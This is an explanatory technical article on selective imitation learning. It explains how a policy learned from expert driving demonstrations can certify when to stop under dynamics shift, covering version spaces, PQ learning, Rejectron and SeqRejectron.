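# Stopping rules for safe imitation learning: certifying when a learned policy may keep acting

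## What does it mean for an imitation learner to stop, and when must it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it, so nobody has to write down a goal or a reward. Driving is one of its oldest applications. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes imitation as the dominant approach in end-to-end driving, where a system maps sensor input directly to driving commands, and traces its first use there to ALVINN, a road-following model by Dean Pomerleau.

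An expert's recordings cover only the conditions in which they were made. In other conditions the learner may have nothing to copy, but an ordinary imitation learner acts anyway. Selective imitation learning also lets the learner stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) is the most direct treatment so far of when a learner should stop and what can be proved about a learner that is able to.

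### A car that learned on dry roads

One example of an imitation learner is a car that learned to drive from human trips on dry asphalt. At each moment the car is in some state, which covers its position, speed and heading, the traffic ahead and the road surface. It then takes an action, which is a setting of the steering and pedals. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one trip, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. The typical recording in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a project in the CARLA driving simulator, lasts 30 seconds at 20 frames a second, so even this short drive has an H of about 600.

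The standard way to get a policy from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded expert state-action pairs by supervised learning. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a person drives a miniature car by remote control while the system stores each camera image with the steering and speed commands of that moment. The policy learns to predict the steering and speed values from the image and a high-level command. Training minimises the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values, with speed errors weighted at most a quarter as much as steering errors. That average covers only images from the person's own driving, so small mistakes can compound once the car steers itself into places the person never went.

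To judge a policy, we assign each step a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and the action, and add up the costs over the trip. The trajectory cost scale, C_max, is an upper bound on that sum. It is 600 for a 600-step trip if every step can cost up to 1, but it is 1 for a trip of any length if the only cost is a one-time cost of 1 for a crash.

The car now moves from dry roads, the training environment M, to icy ones, the test environment N. In the problem that Goel and colleagues set, M and N have the same states, actions, costs and horizon, but they differ in their dynamics, meaning where trips begin and how each state follows from the previous state and action. This difference is the dynamics shift. A steering angle that takes the car round a bend in M may put it into a slide in N.

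In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) laid seven ice patches on a 2.765-kilometre track in a physics-based simulator and recorded how far each controller drove before losing control. Controllers trained only on asphalt covered between 19 and 40 per cent of the track on average, while two whose training included ice covered 59 and 83 per cent. The controller with the best overall performance on the dry track covered 30 per cent. Results varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations of 13 to 26 percentage points over ten runs. These controllers were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) rather than by copying an expert, so the experiment measures the harm of training without ice, not a weakness specific to cloning.

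### Why a learner that must always act has no guarantee

More data will not solve the problem if it comes from the wrong states. Goel and colleagues give the extreme case, where the states the expert visits in M do not overlap with those it visits in N. Even infinitely many demonstrations from M then cannot determine what the expert does in N.

As a toy example, suppose every trip in M is dry and every trip in N is icy, and that a trip in N involves only one decision, at a junction, where the driver can hold the brake pedal down or pump it. In one possible world, holding the pedal stops the car on ice and pumping it sends the car into the junction, so the expert holds. In another, these effects are reversed on ice, so the expert pumps. On dry roads, the experts and their cars behave identically in both worlds.

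The demonstrations from M are then the same in both versions. Film of the icy trips does not help either if it omits the pedals, because both experts roll to the same halt. The learner therefore computes the same policy from these records in both versions. If that policy holds the pedal with probability p, the learner crashes with probability 1 − p in the first version and p in the second, and at least one of these is one half or more. With a loss of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the learner does worse than the expert by at least 0.5 in one of the versions, however much of this data it has. A learner that stops at the first icy state avoids the crash in both versions.

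Complete separation between M and N is an extreme case, but the learner can also fail when they overlap. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied the single-decision forerunner of this problem, a classifier that labels examples one at a time, and pointed out that an adversary who finds one misclassified example can repeat it. A car can also meet the same difficult situation repeatedly without an adversary. In the CARLA training set described above, the brake is on in only 2.0 per cent of the five-frame windows, or about four minutes out of 3.3 hours, so a policy could brake badly and still match the recordings almost everywhere. If the dynamics of N make every trip depend on hard braking, an error that is rare in M becomes constant in N, even at states that occur in both.

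There are ways to keep acting, but they need an assumption about the shift. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), which comes at the problem from control theory, takes it as a premise that no one can guarantee a learned model beyond its expert trajectories without further assumptions. The usual assumption is a limit on how far the dynamics can move. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), for instance, the learner prepares for the worst dynamics in a set: for each state and action, the distribution over next states may differ from the training one by at most a chosen amount ε′ in total variation distance. (That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1.)

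This approach is reasonable when somebody knows roughly how large the shift will be, but it looks much less attractive for ice. If a given speed and steering angle nearly always keep the car in its lane on asphalt and nearly always put it into a slide on ice, the distance is close to 1, and a set that wide includes practically any dynamics. The learner is then back to the two kinds of brakes. Selective imitation drops the assumption about the shift but no longer guarantees that the learner will act everywhere.

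### What the learner has to work with

In Goel and colleagues' problem, the learner receives m labelled demonstrations, which are expert trajectories from M with states and actions recorded, and n unlabelled test trajectories, in which the same expert acts in N but only the states are recorded. The learner never sees any costs and cannot practise in N. It starts with a policy class, Π, the set of policies it can choose from. In the basic version of the problem, Π contains the expert's policy, π⋆.

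A learner may have the expert's states without the actions when its data comes from video, as in Goel and colleagues' example of dashcam footage. A company can log every steering command in its own fleet, but for a new city it may have only public video, which shows where other drivers went but not how they steered. Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*, trained a driving model's video component on more than 1,700 hours of YouTube footage, while the part that learned to drive by imitation had about 100 hours with recorded trajectories. *GHOST* (2026) conservatively estimates that YouTube has hundreds of thousands of hours of dashcam footage, all of it unlabelled, uncalibrated and from a single camera.

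Software can partly fill in the missing actions. *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a model that sorts driving clips into 16 lateral and 6 longitudinal manoeuvres with fairly high precision. But its label "decelerating" means, roughly, that the car lost at least 10 km/h between the first and last second of a clip. Because the label describes the car's motion and not the driver's use of the pedals, it would not separate the two experts at the icy junction.

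Other methods try to recover the action itself. *Inverse dynamics models* infer it from successive states, but *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learning from state-only demonstrations, warns that an accurate one can be hard to learn. Ice adds another problem here, because a model fitted in M captures how pedal pressure relates to loss of speed on asphalt, and that relation changes on ice. *Latent-action methods* use no action labels and infer a hidden variable that stands in for the action. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), that variable can encode camera and background motion while still reproducing the clip.

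The dashcam example makes the theory look more applicable than it is, in two respects. The theory assumes that the learner sees whatever the expert's policy depends on, but video records only part of the state. Black ice, for example, can look like a wet road. The basic problem also has one expert in both environments, whereas public footage comes from many drivers.

### The selective policy

The learner returns a selective policy, which consists of a base policy π and a stopping rule that produces a stopping time τ. At step h, the rule may use the current state and all earlier states and actions, but not the action π is about to take or anything later. If the rule fires at step h, τ = h and π does not act at that step. If it never fires, τ = H + 1 by convention. For example, a car that reaches ice at step 201 and stops there has τ = 201 and has taken 200 actions.

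Goel and colleagues judge the pair (π, τ) by two quantities. One is the stopping rate in the training environment:

α_M(π, τ) = the probability that τ ≤ H when π acts in M.

In words, this is the share of ordinary dry trips that the car fails to finish because it stopped. The other is the stopped regret in the test environment. Write J_N(π, τ; c) for the expected total cost, under the cost function c, of steps 1 to τ − 1 when π acts in N. Then

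Regret_N(π, τ; c) = J_N(π, τ; c) − J_N(π⋆, τ; c).

The second term applies the same stopping rule to the expert's own trips, which it may interrupt at different points from the car's. If the car accumulates an average cost of 0.05 on ice before stopping, and the expert accumulates 0.03 before the rule would have interrupted the expert, the stopped regret is 0.02.

Nothing that happens after the learner stops counts against it, so if a car starts to slide at step 200 and the learner stops at step 201, a crash at step 205 doesn't count. Goel and colleagues therefore also study switched regret, where the expert takes over and the rest of the trip counts too. Their example of a car that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over leaves out this difficulty, because pulling over on ice requires driving on ice.

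### Always stopping and never stopping

The learner has to meet two conditions for a small tolerance ε. *Completeness* requires a stopping rate in M of at most ε, and *soundness* requires a stopped regret in N of at most ε. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A car that stops before its first action has exactly zero regret, because neither it nor the expert under the same rule incurs any costs, but it never drives. A car that never stops is perfectly complete, but on ice it is the ordinary cloned policy with no protection.

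Stopping at random, regardless of the state, does not keep both the stopping rate and the regret low either. Suppose the car tosses a weighted coin before each trip and refuses to start with probability q. Its stopping rate in M is q, and its regret at the icy junction is at least (1 − q)/2 in the worse of the two worlds. No choice of q brings both below ε unless ε is above one third. The rule that stops at the first icy state achieves zero for both, which is possible only because its decision depends on the state.

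An imitation learner needs to distinguish new states where the demonstrations still determine the expert's action from new states where they do not. It can't simply stop at every state missing from the demonstrations, because no two camera images are identical, and a car with that rule would stop almost at once even on a dry road. The policy class makes the distinction possible by limiting how the expert could behave at states outside the recordings. The stopping rules of Goel and colleagues compare policies in the version space, the part of the class that fits the demonstrations.

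Stops are limited in M, where the car has already learned to drive, but not in N, because any general limit there would rule out correct behaviour. At the icy junction, for example, the car should stop once on every trip. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise bound a classifier's rejections on the training distribution, because no absolute bound on the test distribution is possible.

Neither condition penalises needless stopping in N, which is a weakness because some shifts are mild. In the simulations of *SceneFactory* (2026), a policy trained only on dry roads succeeded in 77.9 per cent of cases on dry asphalt and 78.0 per cent on a moderately wet surface, although the average peak deceleration needed to avoid a crash rose from 50.2 to 58.7 metres per second squared. A rule that stopped on every wet trip would still meet both conditions. Goel and colleagues bound the stopping rate in N when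 the expert's state trajectories in the two environments have similar distributions, but that reintroduces an assumption about the size of the shift.

### No worse than the expert

Soundness compares the learner with the expert π⋆. Goel and colleagues do not assume that π⋆ is optimal for the costs in question, and it need not be safe in the everyday sense. Suppose the expert takes icy bends too fast and crashes on one trip in twenty. A car that copies this driving faithfully, and stops no earlier, has a stopped regret of zero. The learner could not do better on purpose, since it never observes the costs and cannot tell the expert's good habits from bad ones.

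So "safe" here means no worse than the expert on average, to within ε. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, an ε of 0.01 permits, on average, one more crash per hundred icy trips than the expert would have had under the same stopping rule.

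## How can disagreement show that the data do not settle an action?

In the simplest case, a task has one decision, so a trajectory is one state and one action. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slippery the road is, and the driver either keeps going (action 0) or brakes (action 1). The policy class Π contains only threshold policies, each of which brakes exactly when the slipperiness is at least its threshold t. In the recordings, the expert kept going at 0.2 and braked at 0.7.

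Every threshold above 0.2 and no higher than 0.7 fits these two recordings. All of these policies keep going at 0.1 and brake at 0.9, so the data settle the action at both states even though the expert never visited either. They do not settle it at 0.5, where the policy with t = 0.4 brakes, the policy with t = 0.6 keeps going, and nothing in the recordings favours one over the other. To be sure of copying the expert, the learner has to abstain between 0.2 and 0.7, but it can act everywhere else. (With only one decision, abstaining and stopping are the same thing.)

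The version space here contains the policies with thresholds above 0.2 and no higher than 0.7. The term goes back to *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which describes a method that represents all the rules consistent with the training data and eliminates those that new examples contradict. Mitchell discussed the method in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

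Under the *unanimity rule*, the learner acts only where every policy in the version space chooses the same action. This is safe if Π contains the expert's policy. That policy fits the expert's own demonstrations, so it is in the version space, and any action that every member chooses must be the expert's. This argument does not depend on how often a state occurs.

Whether the data settle an action depends heavily on Π. If we add policies that brake only within a band of slipperiness, the data no longer settle the action at 0.9, because the expert's band might end at 0.8. If Π contains every possible policy, the data settle no action outside the recorded states. If Π lacks the expert's policy, its members can all agree on the wrong action.

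### How often the learner gets to act

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measured how much the unanimity rule restricts the learner using *coverage*, the probability that the learner acts on a new state from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

As at the icy junction, any action the learner takes could be wrong where two members of the version space disagree. No rule that is certain to make no errors can therefore have higher coverage.

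For threshold policies the cost is small. If the recorded states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the undecided gap has an average width of at most 2/(m + 1), or 0.02 after 99 demonstrations. For finite classes in general, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (|Π| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |Π| is the number of policies. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner acts on at least 93 per cent of states. With a million policies, the bound is empty until there are about 693,000 demonstrations, and a million is a small class, since 20 yes-or-no settings already give more.

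An ordinary learner, which picks any policy that fits and always acts, has a much better bound on its error because |Π| enters only through its logarithm. With a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the error is below 0.2 per cent. The ordinary learner does badly only if the one policy it picked is wrong on many states, whereas under the unanimity rule the surviving policies can together disagree on many states even if each differs from the expert on very few.

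El-Yaniv and Wiener used a class of this kind to prove that their bound is tight up to constants. For example, imagine a town with 1,000 junctions, where each policy in Π brakes at exactly one junction and drives through the rest. Suppose the demonstrations cover 500 junctions and the expert drove through all of them. Each of these junctions rules out only the policy that brakes there. At each of the other 500, one remaining policy brakes and the others drive through, so the learner abstains at all 500. Yet any policy in the version space differs from the expert's at no more than two junctions.

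With an infinite policy class, the coverage can even stay at zero however many demonstrations there are. Suppose states are points in the plane and each policy brakes on one side of a straight line and not on the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the states on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the expert's line between them. Each arc bulges between neighbouring recorded points, so some line that fits all the recordings cuts through the bulge. The policies in the version space therefore agree only at the recorded points on the arcs, and the coverage is zero.

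That distribution was chosen to be difficult. If the states come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener get a useful coverage guarantee for linear policies, because a small subset of the demonstrations then determines the version space. They also found a test for disagreement that takes little computation and doesn't require listing the policies. The learner adds the new state to the demonstrations, once with each action, and checks whether a linear policy still fits them all. If one fits in both cases, two members of the version space disagree about the new state, and the learner abstains.

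All this assumes that some policy fits perfectly. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops that assumption and shows that, under a condition on the class and the noise, a learner that can abstain can in theory match the best policy in its class. The strategy requires finding the policy with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated it with a heuristic.

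### Learners that find out the answer

A learner loses less by abstaining if it then finds out the right answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied this case in *Knows What It Knows*. States arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. At each state the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know", in which case it then observes the right answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions over the whole run must be accurate to within ε. The number of times it outputs "I don't know" must also be bounded.

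For a finite class without noise, the unanimity rule meets these conditions. Whenever surviving policies disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know" and receives the answer, which eliminates at least one of them, so this happens at most |Π| − 1 times. In an example by Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. One customer starts fights, unless another customer is there to prevent them. Ten customers can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times.

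In another of their examples, the version space is infinite but still settles some answers. A driver must choose among three routes. Each road segment has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Driving the middle route reveals that a segment with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a segment with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2 under any weights that fit the data. The data do not determine the cost of a segment with (0, 0, 1). A learner that guesses equal weights, which fit the data, would estimate a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the other two. It would keep driving the middle route and never discover that one of the others costs 12.

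Even with feedback, a learner that must be certain before it acts may have to abstain many times. Suppose the expert brakes only when a particular combination of n yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues point out that a learner that is not allowed to guess may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may abstain roughly a million times.

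In selective imitation, the learner gets no answer after it stops, so its version space does not shrink and the same disagreement can stop it on every trip. It needs another way to decide which disagreements to ignore.

### What unlabelled test data add

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PQ learning*, which gives up certainty and uses unlabelled test data instead. The learner has labelled states from the training distribution P and unlabelled states from the test distribution Q, which can differ arbitrarily from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, its rejection rate on P plus its error rate on Q must be at most ε, where an error means that the learner acts and its action differs from the expert's. This is selective imitation with H = 1 and a loss of 1 for each wrong action.

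Unlabelled test states show where a mistake would be frequent, even though they carry no information about what the expert does. Suppose again that each policy brakes only within a band of slipperiness, and that the expert never braked in the recordings. A narrow enough band fits between any two recorded states, so under the unanimity rule the learner abstains at every new state. But if the learner also has 1,000 unlabelled test states and only three fall in a particular gap between recorded states, driving through that gap causes at most three errors on them, even if the expert's band lies there. The learner can therefore act in all the gaps with few test states and abstain only in the crowded ones.

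In return, PQ learning gives a narrower guarantee. It bounds the error only under the Q that produced the unlabelled data, whereas the unanimity rule is right at every state where it lets the learner act. If a car's unlabelled data is film from icy roads, the car has no guarantee on gravel. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can cover k test distributions at once by mixing their unlabelled states with some from P, but it must then meet a tolerance of ε/(k + 1). For ice, snow and gravel together, that tolerance is ε/4. Since the data needed grows as 1/ε², covering all three takes about 16 times as much data as a single run at tolerance ε.

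A low rejection rate on P also limits some of the rejections on Q. If certain states are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the probability of meeting and rejecting one of them under Q is at most Λ times the rejection rate on P. For example, if the rejection rate on P is 1 per cent and these states are at most five times as common on the new roads, that probability is at most 5 per cent. The limit does not apply to states that never occur under P.

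### How Rejectron finds the disagreements that matter

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for PQ learning is called *Rejectron*. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

1. Fit a base policy π to the labelled demonstrations.
2. Search Π for the policy with the highest score. The score is the share of test states that the learner still accepts and on which the policy disagrees with π, minus m + 1 times the share of training states on which it disagrees with π.
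3. If the highest score is at most ε, finish.
4. Otherwise, reject every state at which that policy and π disagree, and go back to step 2.

The penalty in step 2 keeps the search inside the version space. A single disagreement on the m training states lowers a policy's score by (m + 1)/m, which is more than the policy could gain by disagreeing on every test state. Any policy that disagrees on a training state therefore scores below zero, which is π's score.

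The search in step 2 is an ordinary training run on artificial data. Each training state appears m + 1 times with the action π takes there, and each accepted test state appears once with the opposite action. The policy with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. The algorithm therefore trains a policy to disagree with π on as many accepted test states as the demonstrations allow.

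In the town with 1,000 junctions, suppose ordinary trips are spread evenly over all the junctions, but 30 per cent of the test states are at junction 600, which the recordings missed. The rest are spread evenly over the other 499 unrecorded junctions, at about 0.14 per cent each. Let π brake at junction 501 and let ε be 1 per cent. The first search finds the policy that brakes at junction 600, because it disagrees with π on about 30 per cent of the test states. The learner then rejects junctions 600 and 501, where the two policies differ. In the next round, no remaining policy can score more than 0.14 per cent, which is below ε, so the algorithm finishes. The learner abstains on 0.2 per cent of ordinary trips, compared with 50 per cent under the unanimity rule, and errs on at most 0.14 per cent of the test states.

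The general proof has the same structure. The expert's policy is always among the candidates in step 2. After the last round, it disagrees with π on at most ε of the test states, because otherwise the search would have found it, or another policy with a higher score, and the algorithm would have continued. Each round removes more than ε of the test states, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The learner never rejects a training state, and because only a few policies determine what it rejects, it will rarely reject new states from P either. Goel and colleagues build on this by using a small set of validators to monitor whole trajectories.

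The result is fairly strong because the algorithm sees the test states before it decides what to reject. In a second version of the guarantee, an adversary who knows the expert's policy, the training data and π can choose any test states. But if the adversary repeats one of π's errors thousands of times, that error becomes easy to find.

### Why the data needed grows as 1/ε²

The bound depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, d, which is the largest number of states that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in the plane. With m labelled and m unlabelled states, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron has an error rate of at most 2ε\* on Q and a rejection rate of at most ε\* on P, where

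ε\* = √(8d ln(2m) / m) + 8 ln(16/δ) / m.

The constants are large. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 states of each kind, ε\* is about 0.1, so the theorem allows errors on a fifth of the test states. Reducing ε\* to 0.01 takes about 14 million states of each kind. These guarantees are too weak to certify a car, though the theorem covers the worst case and a learner may do much better in practice.

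The square root matters more than the constants. When the training and test distributions are the same and the learner always acts, the error falls roughly as d/m. In PQ learning it falls as √(d/m), because each of the 1/ε rounds can add rejections of order d/m on P. These rejections total about d/(mε), and setting that equal to ε gives ε = √(d/m), ignoring logarithms.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there are a class and a pair of distributions for which any learner given m labelled states has an error plus rejection rate of at least a constant times √(d/m) for some expert in the class. Keeping that sum below ε therefore requires on the order of d/ε² labelled states, so reducing ε by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many. Since PQ learning is the one-step case of selective imitation, the same lower bound applies to imitating deterministic policies.

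A small example, simpler than the proof, shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 rare junctions, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P but 1 in 100 under Q, and the expert brakes at exactly one of them. After 10,000 demonstrations, about 37 of the junctions will be missing from the recordings. If the one that needs braking is among them, abstaining at all 37 rejects 0.37 per cent of ordinary trips, while driving through all 37 causes an error on 1 per cent of test trips. Both rates are far above 1 in 10,000, roughly the error expected from ordinary learning with this much data.

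Unlabelled data cannot help in this example, because the learner could know P and Q perfectly and still not know which junction needs braking. In other cases, a shortage of unlabelled data can limit the learner. When an adversary may alter the test states, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples of each kind, labelled and unlabelled. Goel and colleagues show that running Rejectron separately at each step of a multi-step task would increase the requirement further, before they turn to whole trajectories.

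### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half were capitals. For the other half of the second set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, changing the brightness of a single pixel by at most 4 levels out of 256.

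For comparison they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain using training data alone. It performed well on the test set with capitals, rejecting 45.89 per cent of the images with an error rate of 0.81 per cent. On the near-copies it rejected 24.04 per cent, hardly more than the 21.08 per cent it rejected of ordinary letters, and its error rate was 76.78 per cent. That error rate is too high for a test set in which half the images are ordinary letters, so it presumably refers to the near-copies alone. SelectiveNet could not detect that one odd image had appeared thousands of times.

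Their own method in this experiment was a simplified, single-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that chooses what to reject without using labels. They trained one model to tell training images from test images and rejected any image that looked enough like test data. They plot the results for different thresholds, and at a suitable threshold the method rejected few ordinary letters and had a low error rate on the test set.

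This evidence is encouraging but limited. Without test labels, a learner can measure its rejection rate at each threshold but not its error rate, so it still needs a way to choose the threshold. The shortcut also tests whether an input is unfamiliar instead of whether policies disagree on it. In the first example of this section, it could reject a slipperiness of 0.9 because no recording was that slippery, even though every threshold policy brakes there.

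### What it costs to compute

Rejectron needs few rounds, but each one can be hard to compute. Its artificial dataset may contain actions that no policy in Π can fit, so step 2 amounts to finding the best policy on arbitrarily noisy data. This problem is called *agnostic learning*, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for many classes.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning requires something weaker, called *reliable learning*. A reliable learner must almost never make one kind of error, such as braking when it should not, and must make about as few errors of the other kind as the best policy that never makes the first kind. They proved that an efficient reliable learner for a class yields an efficient PQ learner, and vice versa.

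Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first fits a base policy, then handles the states where that policy brakes separately from those where it keeps going. On the "keep going" side, it mixes training states, labeled with the expert's actions, with test states, all labeled "brake". A reliable learner searches this mixture for test states it can label "brake" without also labeling many training states "brake" where the expert kept going. The algorithm rejects those test states and repeats the search until little is left to find. It then does the same on the other side with the actions reversed. The expert's own policy is always a valid answer to the search, because it never brakes at a training state where the expert kept going. So if the expert brakes at many of the remaining test states, the reliable learner must find something to reject.

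The split into two sides is necessary. Suppose each policy is a line through the origin, the training states are a point u and its mirror image −u, and the test data adds another pair, v and −v. The actions at ±u do not settle those at ±v, so the learner must keep the first pair and reject the second. But a line through the origin always puts a point and its mirror image on opposite sides, so no policy can separate one pair from the other. After the split, each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate them.

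Kalai and Kanade also give evidence that PQ learning is harder than ordinary noise-free learning but easier than agnostic learning. Parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen bits are on, have no known noise-tolerant learning algorithm, but they are easy to PQ-learn. As in the route-planning example, the learner uses linear algebra to find which answers follow from the data and rejects the rest. Conjunctions ("brake if it is wet and dark") are easy to learn without noise, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient learner for arbitrary "or"s of conjunctions, a problem that has been open since 1984. In practice, Kalai and Kanade suggest approximating a reliable learner with a standard classifier that weights one kind of error heavily, but their proof does not cover this approximation.

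Later algorithms run faster by making assumptions about the training data or giving the learner more information. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) assumes that the training states have a Gaussian distribution and gives a PQ learner for halfspaces, which extend straight-line policies to higher dimensions. Its running time is polynomial in D^log(1/ε), where D is the number of dimensions and ε is the tolerance, so the exponent grows as ε shrinks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a classifier by polynomial regression, then uses unlabelled states from both distributions to filter out states where its training accuracy may not carry over.

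*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also covers halfspaces, but lets the learner make queries, which normally means asking for the correct label of any point it chooses. The algorithm transforms the data so that a substantial share of the points lies well away from the boundary, trains PQ learners that are accurate on such points, and rejects any point that none of them accepts. In driving, the learner would have to ask the expert what to do in arbitrary road conditions, which it cannot do if it has only recordings.

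## How does a small set of policies decide when to stop?

Rejectron decides about one state at a time. On a longer task, if the learner stops by the step where its base policy would first deviate from the expert, it takes only actions the expert would have taken. Goel and colleagues designed SeqRejectron around this first deviation. The learner checks its base policy against a few validators, which are other policies that fit the demonstrations, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently.

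All policies in this section are deterministic, so any two policies either agree or disagree at a given state.

### The algorithm

SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. Keep every policy in Π that chooses the expert's action at all m × H recorded states. These policies form the version space.
2. Pick any policy in the version space as the base policy, π₀.
3. Use the unlabelled test trajectories to compute a probability distribution q over small sets of validators from the version space.
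4. Draw several sets from q and merge them into one set, Φ.
5. Act with π₀. Before each action, check what every validator in Φ would do in the current state, and stop at the first disagreement.

For a trajectory T, τ_π(T) is the first step at which the policy π disagrees with π₀, and τ_Φ(T) is the first step at which any policy in Φ does. Each equals H + 1 if there is no such step. The set Φ stops as soon as one of its policies disagrees with π₀, so τ_Φ(T) is the smallest τ_π(T) among the policies in Φ.

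Step 3 is the hard step. It can use recordings that omit the expert's actions because the learner only has to run two policies on each recorded state and compare the actions they output.

The film shows only the expert's trips, but the learner needs to know what would happen if it drove itself. Until π₀ first departs from the expert, the two take the same action in every state, so they reach any given state with the same probability. Goel and colleagues prove that any event settled by that point is equally likely whether π₀ or the expert is driving. Whether the validators have disagreed in time is settled by then, so the learner can use the expert's trips to estimate how often it would stop too late when driving itself.

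### Why the set must be small

Making every policy in the version space a validator would be safest, because the set would then include the expert's policy and the learner could never stop too late. But the learner would stop far too often, because this is the unanimity rule applied at every step.

In the town with 1,000 junctions, each policy brakes at exactly one junction and the recordings cover 500. Suppose each dry trip passes ten junctions chosen at random. If the whole version space serves as validators, the car stops at every unrecorded junction and fails to finish 99.9 per cent of dry trips. With ten validators, it stops at 11 junctions (one for each validator, plus the one where π₀ brakes) and fails to finish about 10 per cent. Each validator agrees with π₀ on every demonstration, so it should rarely stop a new trip in M, but the chance of a stop grows as validators are added.

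With too few validators, the car may stop too late. A stop is late if τ_Φ(T) > τ_π⋆(T), because π₀ has already departed from the expert by then. If the two steps are equal, the car stops in time because the learner checks for disagreement before π₀ acts.

The learner can't calculate τ_π⋆(T) because the expert's policy, π⋆, is unknown. It could be any policy in the version space, so a small set has to protect the learner whichever one it is, even if it is outside the set. Goel and colleagues see no obvious reason why one fixed small set should do this, so they draw the set at random. This helps because the expert's policy doesn't depend on the draw. A set may fail to protect against some policies, as long as the draw is unlikely to produce a set that fails for the expert's.

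### An example with four policies

Suppose the learner has film of three icy trips, each with H = 10 steps. Trip 1 crosses a bridge at step 3, trip 2 goes round a bend at step 4, and trip 3 descends a hill at step 5. All three reach a junction at step 7. The base policy π₀ keeps going throughout. Four other policies also fit the dry recordings, and each brakes at one kind of place when there is ice. The table gives the step at which each policy first disagrees with π₀, where 11 means it never does.

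| Policy | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes on icy bridges | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Brakes on icy bends | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Brakes on icy hills | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Brakes at icy junctions | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the validators are the bridge and bend policies, the car stops at step 3 on trip 1 and step 4 on trip 2, and it never stops on trip 3. This is fine if the expert follows either of those policies. If the expert follows the hill or junction policy instead, the car is late on one trip in three. On trip 3, it drives down the hill where the hill policy would have braked, and nothing stops it before the junction.

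Now suppose the learner draws one of the three possible pairs of the bridge, bend and hill policies, each with probability 1/3. If the expert follows the hill policy, the pair omits it with probability 1/3, and when it does, the car is late on one trip in three. The late-stop rate is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and by symmetry it is the same for the bridge and bend policies. If the expert follows the junction policy, the car is late on exactly one trip in three whichever pair is drawn, so the rate is 1/3.

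SeqRejectron relies on a worst-case rate of at most 1/(K + 1) for a set of K validators. For K = 2 the bound is 1/3, which this distribution only just meets. The distribution's worst-case rate is no better than that of a fixed pair, because it never uses the junction policy as a validator.

A better distribution draws one of the same three pairs half the time, and otherwise draws the junction policy and one of the other three policies. The late-stop rate is then 1/6 against all four policies. No distribution over pairs can do better, because if the expert is equally likely to follow any of the four, every pair is late on at least 1/6 of trips on average. Every fixed pair has a rate of at least 1/3 against some policy, so randomising halves the worst case here.

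### Why a good distribution always exists

Goel and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 shows that the example is not a special case. Write L(π, Φ) for the late-stop rate of the set Φ against the policy π, which is the share of the n test trajectories on which τ_Φ(T) > τ_π(T). For any target rate ρ between 0 and 1, let K be 1/ρ rounded up. The lemma states that there is a distribution q over sets of at most K policies from the version space such that

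E_{Φ∼q}[L(π, Φ)] ≤ ρ for every π in the version space.

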